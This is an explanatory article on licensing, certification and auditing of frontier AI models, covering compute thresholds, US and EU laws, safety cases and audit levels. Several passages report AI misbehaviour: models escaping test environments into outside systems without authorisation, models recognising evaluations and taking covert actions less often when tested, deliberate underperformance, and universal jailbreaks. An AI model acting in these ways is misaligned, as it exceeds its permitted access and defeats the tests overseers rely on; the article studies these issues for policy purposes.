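# Licensing and certification for access to general-purpose AI

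## What can be licensed, and what a licence does

Licensing general-purpose AI means requiring a company to get a public authority's permission before it trains, releases, exports or uses a powerful AI model. Airlines, power plants, drug makers and banks have for decades needed permission before they start operating, and they keep reporting to the authority afterwards. Proposals to treat AI developers the same way reached the US Senate in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 American companies were in practice clearing some releases with the federal government first.

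A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, from drafting a contract to finding faults in software, and other companies can build it into their own products. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. According to Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a developer makes one by securing thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, starting with a system full of random numbers, and running enormous quantities of data through the system until it can write software or solve mathematical problems. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

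### Registration, certification and licensing

Writers on AI policy use these terms loosely and sometimes apply different ones to the same scheme. Readers can tell the arrangements apart by what each allows a company to do lawfully when the authority has not responded.

Under a duty of registration, a company must tell the authority who it is and what it is doing, but it may go ahead without waiting for an answer. The authority learns about the industry but gains no veto. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) regard this knowledge of the industry as necessary for any well-aimed rule.

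Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. A company may normally sell its product without a certificate, but it risks losing buyers who look for one. If a statute makes the certificate a condition of sale, the certificate functions as a licence.

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An applicant who gets no answer may not proceed, so a slow authority can hold up a launch as effectively as one that opposes it.

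Continuing duties apply without any decision by the authority. A developer may have to report accidents, keep its weights secure or submit to audits, in which an outside party checks whether the developer follows a rule or its own policy. The developer carries on with its work, and the authority looks for breaches and punishes them afterwards. Most licences include such duties as conditions, so a developer that breaches one can lose its licence. For a company with one main product, that threat can be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

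A scheme's name is a poor guide to what kind of scheme it is. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must "register". But Anderljung and colleagues list the programme as an approval regime, because it also requires inspections and security risk assessments, which are meant to keep bad actors away from the material.

A licence and a power to stop also differ in what happens if the government does nothing. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than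 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would have to run tests and file reports, but they could go ahead if the government did nothing.

De facto licensing is harder to classify because no law requires permission, but companies still wait for official approval to avoid the consequences of refusing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 states that it authorises no mandatory licence for AI models. Yet later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces these events up to 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)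 records that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the developers probably judged that resisting would harm them more than complying.

For the company, this can be worse than a licence in the strict sense. A licensing statute would normally set out what the company had to prove and provide for a decision it could challenge. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the administration did not seem to know in June 2026 which safety standards would satisfy it.

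### The five objects of a licence

A government can license an entity or an activity, as Anderljung and colleagues note. Licensing an entity means approving the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed this in October 2026 in her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not introduced as a bill. Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A smaller company would need a charter from a new federal authority, and charters would need reapproval every ten years.

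Training is the earliest activity that could be licensed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual route in which companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually perhaps wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do. Only the approval requirement would make this a licence. The table covers these two objects along with the release of the model, the data centre and the user.

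| Object | What the permission allows | Comparable regime or proposal | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Operating as an AI company | Bank charters; Jayapal's framework | A dangerous model from an approved company |
| Training run | Starting to train a frontier model | Special certificates for experimental aircraft | Abilities that nobody foresaw when training began |
| Release | Offering the model to customers, or publishing its weights | Approval of new drugs | Theft before release; use inside the company |
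| Data centre | Hosting frontier training at that site | The site licence that Smith outlines | Use of the finished model elsewhere |
| User | Using the model, or its most dangerous functions | US rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens | Anyone who gets hold of the weights or of an approved user's account |

What a licence covers partly determines when the authority must decide. Before training, the authority can still prevent the model from being built, but it has only forecasts of what the model will do. Before release, it can test the finished model, but by then the developer has paid for training and someone may already have had a chance to steal the weights.

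Regimes can combine objects to get round this. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and need a third to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also issue one licence before development begins and attach conditions to everything that follows, or it could require a licence only for release but refuse it to any developer that had trained the model carelessly. The last design spares the authority much paperwork, but the authority would discover an insecure data centre only after the model had been there for months.

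### Control after permission

How much a licence can achieve after approval depends on where the model's weights are. A developer that offers API access keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the network. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI did this with its most capable models and that it allowed the company to monitor misuse and act on it. An authority can therefore require such a developer to watch for certain requests, drop a customer, or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026 after the Commerce Department placed export controls on them. Anthropic could do so because its customers had no copies of the models.

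Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download or modify the model, as Smith observes of Meta's Llama models. An authority that later revokes permission can forbid the developer to distribute more copies, but it cannot recall those already in circulation or impose new safeguards on them. The decision to permit publication is therefore close to final, and the authority has to consider what others might do to the model as well as how it behaves on release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) accordingly treats publishing the weights and opening an API as separate gates.

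A developer has the most control over a model it uses only internally, and the authority can see little of that use. A licence that covers only release does not apply while a company runs a model for its own research, which it may do for months or without ever selling the model. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies test models with hired workers and use them in-house before any launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. The gap has since grown. Frontier models now write internal code themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One American response is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend "development, deployment, or internal use" in an emergency, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*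 (2026) describes. This is again a power to stop and not a licence, but it covers models that have not been released.

### The case for permission in advance, and against it

The usual alternative to a licence is liability, under which a company acts as it sees fit and pays if it does damage. For most products liability takes less work, because nobody has to examine the harmless majority.

Liability deters a company from causing harm only if the company can pay for the damage. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece of October 2026, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can cover an explosion at a chemical plant but not a catastrophe, because they assume that money can make good the harm afterwards. Liability also weakens as a deterrent for harms far smaller than human extinction. Suppose a company has assets of $50 billion and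 its activity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is a thousandth of its assets, or $50 million. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $50 million on a precaution, even one that would prevent the full $1 billion of expected damage. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, but only up to the sum that insurers will cover.

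Liability also depends on the company knowing its risks well enough for the threat of a lawsuit to change its conduct, and developers of frontier models often lack that knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and Smith noted in early 2024 that leading developers were still finding safety problems after deployment. A licence requires the developer to look for risks beforehand and show an outsider what it found. If the developer releases a model by publishing its weights, a court can later award damages but cannot undo the release.

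Even people who favour licensing worry about delay. Mark and Scher call approval regulation a sound policy but warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving field. While the authority reviews a model, no lawful user has access to it, and foreign competitors continue developing theirs. RANE judged that the American restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow domestic innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

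An authority can also make the wrong decision. Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy, and although testing has advanced since 2024, a licence is only as reliable as the test behind it. A poor test leads the authority to approve dangerous models and refuse harmless ones. A large developer can also absorb application costs that would put a small one out of business, and Smith warns that an overcomplicated regime could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. They also worry that an authority short of expertise will come to depend on the companies it oversees.

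Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, objects to a single licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He doubts that it could master the range of risks that a general-purpose technology poses, and he thinks it would concentrate too much power over that technology. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, similarly fears that under the informal system a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

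These objections are strongest against a broad licensing requirement. The argument about harm that cannot be compensated applies only to models that could cause it, and Anderljung and colleagues limit their case for licensing to the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. The case for requiring approval before release is also stronger when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. An authority that wrongly approves a model offered through an API can still order its withdrawal, though some damage may come first, but it cannot recall weights once they are published.

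### The proposals of 2023

The idea entered American politics at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also proposed safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product reached a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think a new agency was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded under questioning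 that some models might need a licence. Altman was asking for rules that would bind his own company, but not immediately. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind the approach to artificial general intelligence, not what models could do at the time.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a series of increasingly strict measures. The first were standards and registration, followed by an authority with power to punish breaches, and finally a licence for wide deployment and potentially for development. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

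On 8 September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. The text mentions registration and licensing together, but it attaches the conditions to a licence. These are risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, with audits of the companies that apply. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) counted the framework and Altman's testimony among several prominent calls for approval regulation, and found that nobody had yet worked out in detail how such a regime would run.

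By the summer of 2026 the federal government was deciding case by case when American companies could offer their strongest models to the public, although Congress had never created the licence Altman described. In early December AP still found no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a federal AI law should contain.

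## Which models and companies need permission

A company has to know whether it needs a licence before it starts the activity the licence covers. To decide which models and companies a law applies to, lawmakers have tried criteria based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, and the size of the company behind it. In Europe and the United States, meeting these criteria has so far mostly triggered lighter duties than licensing, such as notifying an authority or publishing a safety plan. A licensing statute could use the same criteria, but they would have the same faults.

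### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026.

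A developer can work out the figure before training starts. For large language models in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

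6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That much compute is well above the European threshold and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer would need to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

The Commission also accepts a calculation based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would take about 53 days to train the same model.

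Because developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Testing the finished model could not warn an authority this early. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so a model whose developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have exceeded the threshold.

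A developer can contest the presumption by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document listed the criteria for designation among the lower-priority rules for 2026, so much depends on the compute figure for now.

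### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years until it has fallen tenfold is

t = ln 10 / ln g.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop happens in about 1.3 years. A developer could then match a model that American rules covered two years earlier while staying far below the rules' compute threshold.

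The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The study measured how well models predict text, and its data stop before developers began training models to reason at length. The compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, may fall faster or slower.

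A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as budgets grow and chips improve. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer exceptional, but also more of the efficient models that can do what only the largest once could.

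The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold without a new statute, and the AI Act's preamble calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an Under Secretary of Commerce review the American thresholds at least every two years, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. If 10^25 FLOP became enough to build a dangerous model, meeting that requirement would mean lowering the threshold, which only Congress could do.

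### Capable models below the line

Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a model's answers by giving it more time to work on each question, and this inference compute does not count towards the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, trace the change to OpenAI's September 2024 model o1, which was trained to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields, although training the mini models probably took nowhere near 10^26 FLOP. Customers can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task. An authority that tests a model under a tight limit on inference compute may therefore approve it without seeing what it can do when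 customers use more.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. If that output is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples the developer discarded, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate one trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Another company adds nine trillion tokens from public sources and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on the combined data, using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Regardless of how much the small model learned from the large one, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold.

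A developer that distils its own model is less able to avoid the obligations for general-purpose models, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on its model as part of that model's lifecycle. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) infers that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the original did.

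Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new material, takes even less compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of that amount, but may be enough to teach it a dangerous speciality if the tokens are well chosen. The FRONTIER Act instead adds the fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run.

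Legislators could close some of these gaps with more detailed counting rules, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect those rules to need more and more detail. They ask how a law should treat a training run that fails and restarts, a model that keeps learning after release, or a cheap model whose design was discovered using a more expensive one. If two states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would also have a reason to choose training methods that keep the official total low.

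### Testing for the capability itself

Testing what a model can do would avoid the counting problem. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model is a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency's director sets with a classified benchmark. The order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

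A developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered because it knows neither the test questions nor the pass mark. It can guess from public cybersecurity tests, but a high score on those does not show how the model would do on the secret ones. The government has good reasons for secrecy, since a published benchmark could reveal which attacks it fears most, and a developer could train its model to score below the threshold. While the framework is voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong breaks no law. Under a licensing statute, it could commit an offence by releasing a model it had no way of knowing was covered. The statute would also need a second, public threshold, perhaps based on compute, to tell developers when to submit a model, and a deadline for the government's answer.

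The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. This keeps the list of covered models short. But a model that led the field one year could fall below the standard two years later while still being able to do as much harm as before.

Developers can also set capability thresholds themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish the risk thresholds they use, assess each model against them and consider the results when deciding whether to release it or use it internally. A company knows its own models best and can revise its thresholds faster than a legislature, but it has a commercial interest in setting them high. The bill would therefore have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' plans.

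The developer does much of the testing, regardless of who sets the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. They add that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Requiring companies to test regardless of what they expect to find would weaken the incentive not to look, but the law would then need another way to decide who must test.

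### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define coverage by company, and their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. When they wrote, only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, and this group changes more slowly than training methods do. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its methods.

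Basing the permission requirement on the company also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's unpublished training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. The authors compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. A drug maker's actions, by contrast, do not usually make a drug riskier after it has left the factory.

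A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act adds up the figures of a developer and its affiliates. A harder objection is that efficiency gains, which also weaken compute thresholds, could let firms well behind the frontier build models that help with biological weapons, and a billion-dollar threshold would miss those firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to this.

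Even with a company trigger, a law that requires permission for each release has to say which updates need a fresh application. A disclosure law can avoid this question by having covered companies report at regular intervals, since it then hardly matters whether an update counts as a new model. The FRONTIER Act does not require permission, but it still needs a similar rule for its reporting duties and leaves the criteria to the Under Secretary.

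Legislators have generally combined a test of the company, such as its revenue, with a compute threshold. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Utah's HB 286 used a similar figure but died in the state Senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act. The Act measures revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, and a developer must pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

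| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety plan; registration; a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

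A laboratory that spends billions from investors but has little to sell would stay in the lowest tier, however advanced its models are. The Commerce Department could still suspend the laboratory's models in an emergency, because that power covers all three tiers.

### Whether licensing shuts out small developers

Opponents of licensing often suspect that large developers want it to keep competitors out. Some early support did come from large developers, most notably in Altman's testimony. But IBM was already sceptical in 2023, and by 2026 neither OpenAI in its statements nor Anthropic in its draft bill favoured clearance before release as a lasting rule. A licensing regime could still favour large companies whether or not they support it.

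Supporters of thresholds reply that small companies fall below them. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covers only a "handful of companies" and does not regulate start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He did not estimate what compliance would cost, and neither does Trahan's summary.

The cost of compliance has not been measured, but suppose it is $10 million a year. A developer that just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would add 3% to its budget. It would add 20% for a company that spends $50 million a year, but the Act would exempt that company from the safety plan and the audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so duties that cost around $10 million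 are unlikely to decide whether a company can compete at the frontier.

This reply is weaker for a licence, because the applicant must also wait for approval. A company with many products can survive a three-month delay to one of them, while a young rival with a single model may run out of money. An exemption for small developers does not help that rival, since it must exceed the exemption's threshold to compete with the leaders.

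The thresholds may also unintentionally cover some small companies. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a freely available model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might count as having trained a frontier model and have to submit the public report and the incident reports. The European rule would exempt the start-up unless its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

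Exempting small companies has not won over opponents. HB 286 applied its heaviest duties only to companies earning at least $500 million a year. The White House still told Utah's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast.

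## Certification and independent audit

Thresholds determine which developers a rule covers, but someone must still judge whether those developers comply. Governments often leave this to private assessors, who check companies against a written standard and charge them for it.

Certification requires a standard specific enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict on the same company. The applicant collects evidence, such as test results, logs and minutes of meetings. An assessor examines the evidence, interviews staff and may repeat some of the tests. It then either issues a certificate for a stated scope and period or lists the failings the applicant must correct first. While the certificate is valid, the assessor returns for surveillance visits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the standard. These later checks matter as much as the first verdict,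 because a company that expects none has little reason to keep up practices it adopted for the assessment.

### What a certificate covers

The best-known international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. To certify an organisation, an assessor first reads its documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

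Such a certificate shows that a company has a working procedure for managing risk, but not that any particular model is safe, because the company largely decides for itself which risks to accept. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. It has since reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The incidents do not prove that the assessor made a mistake, because the standard requires a company to find and correct its failures but does not limit how serious they may be.

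An assessor can also check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Large developers publish policies listing the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. An audit can establish that the company ran the tests it promised and that the people who approved the release saw the results. But a company with a weak policy can comply with it fully and still release a dangerous model. Auditing developers against their own policies also gives them a reason to commit to less.

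A certificate for one model's behaviour would come closest to what the public wants to know, but it would apply only to the version tested, with the tools and safeguards in place at the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a developer can change the risk considerably by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter, even if the underlying model stays the same. They expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that each finding lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

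### What a test of a model can establish

Tests for dangerous abilities are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated company network clearly can do so, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and doing it poorly can make a model look safer than it is.

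The result of a safeguard test also depends on how long the assessor has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, which is an input that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. They needed about ten minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The developer's safeguards had improved, but an assessor with only an hour would have passed the second model even though its safeguards could still be broken.

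Even a thorough test leaves room for rare failures. Suppose an assessor sends a model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model in truth complies with a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the assessor cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n.

A model that refuses 1,000 harmful test requests in a row might still comply with 0.3% of harmful requests. If it received a million of them a day, that would be 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. Attackers look for wording that nobody has tested, so they may succeed far more often.

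Models can recognise tests, which is a harder problem for assessors. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts in which a model worked through a task with tools, the setting that matters most for cyberattacks and loss of control.

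Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a task called for. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

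These measurements concern models from 2025, and testers have improved their methods since. An authority can safely refuse or restrict a model that did something dangerous in a test, but even with better tests, it needs more than a clean result to conclude that a model is harmless.

### Safety cases

In nuclear power, railways and defence, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer must write the argument, and the assessor looks for flaws in it. With a checklist, the authority instead decides in advance which tests are sufficient.

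For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it over an API will not materially help anyone to attack a water utility. The developer would divide this into smaller claims: that the model cannot complete certain steps of an attack, that filters catch most requests for help with the remaining steps, and that staff will notice and block customers who keep trying. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the model fails to complete a step in testing, the developer must explain why this shows that the model lacks the ability, and not that the testers failed to elicit it. If a later test shows that the model can complete the step, the assessor can see which part of the argument has failed.

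*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer can argue that controls on the model would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one although it could. The first argument has become hard to make about cyberattacks now that models have entered outside systems during tests. The other two depend on how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm, and the model's ability to recognise tests weakens evidence about this behaviour the most.

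A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although contractors had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe. The people who wrote and checked it should have looked for hazards instead of setting out to document safety. An AI developer with a launch date would face a similar temptation, so an assessor needs enough skill and time to challenge the developer's argument.

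### How far an auditor looks

A sound argument about one model may still leave out the greatest risk at the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its public service well but leaves the servers that store its weights exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had approved. An auditor might also approve the flagship product while the company's own researchers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions.

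The paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), therefore proposes auditing the whole company and stating how far readers can rely on the result. Its four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it must accept without checking.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model over an API, with some internal documents | Findings about one system, which rely heavily on the company's statements |
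| 2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the models' internals, test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Findings about company practice, which may still miss deliberate deception |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any area of concern | Detection of subtler errors and some attempts to deceive |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance as a whole | Confidence that the company is not hiding anything significant |

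At level 1, for example, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and can test the model with some safeguards switched off. At level 2, it also repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that the company described them accurately, and looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. It tries to confirm statistically that the model it examined is the one customers use.

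Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they described level 1 as the best of current practice and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The available audits are therefore better at catching honest mistakes than fraud. Brundage and colleagues have some stake in the subject, since AVERI campaigns for compulsory audits and several of them work for organisations that test AI systems. Their admission that auditors cannot yet reliably detect deception is more credible because it goes against that interest.

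### The Illinois law and the White House accord

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York, which rely mainly on developers' own disclosures.

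The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The thresholds are the same as in California and New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A company above both must hire an auditor every year to check that it has published a safety framework, follows it and makes the required disclosures about new models. The framework must cover public releases, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. But the company sets its own risk thresholds, so the auditor mainly checks whether it follows its own policy.

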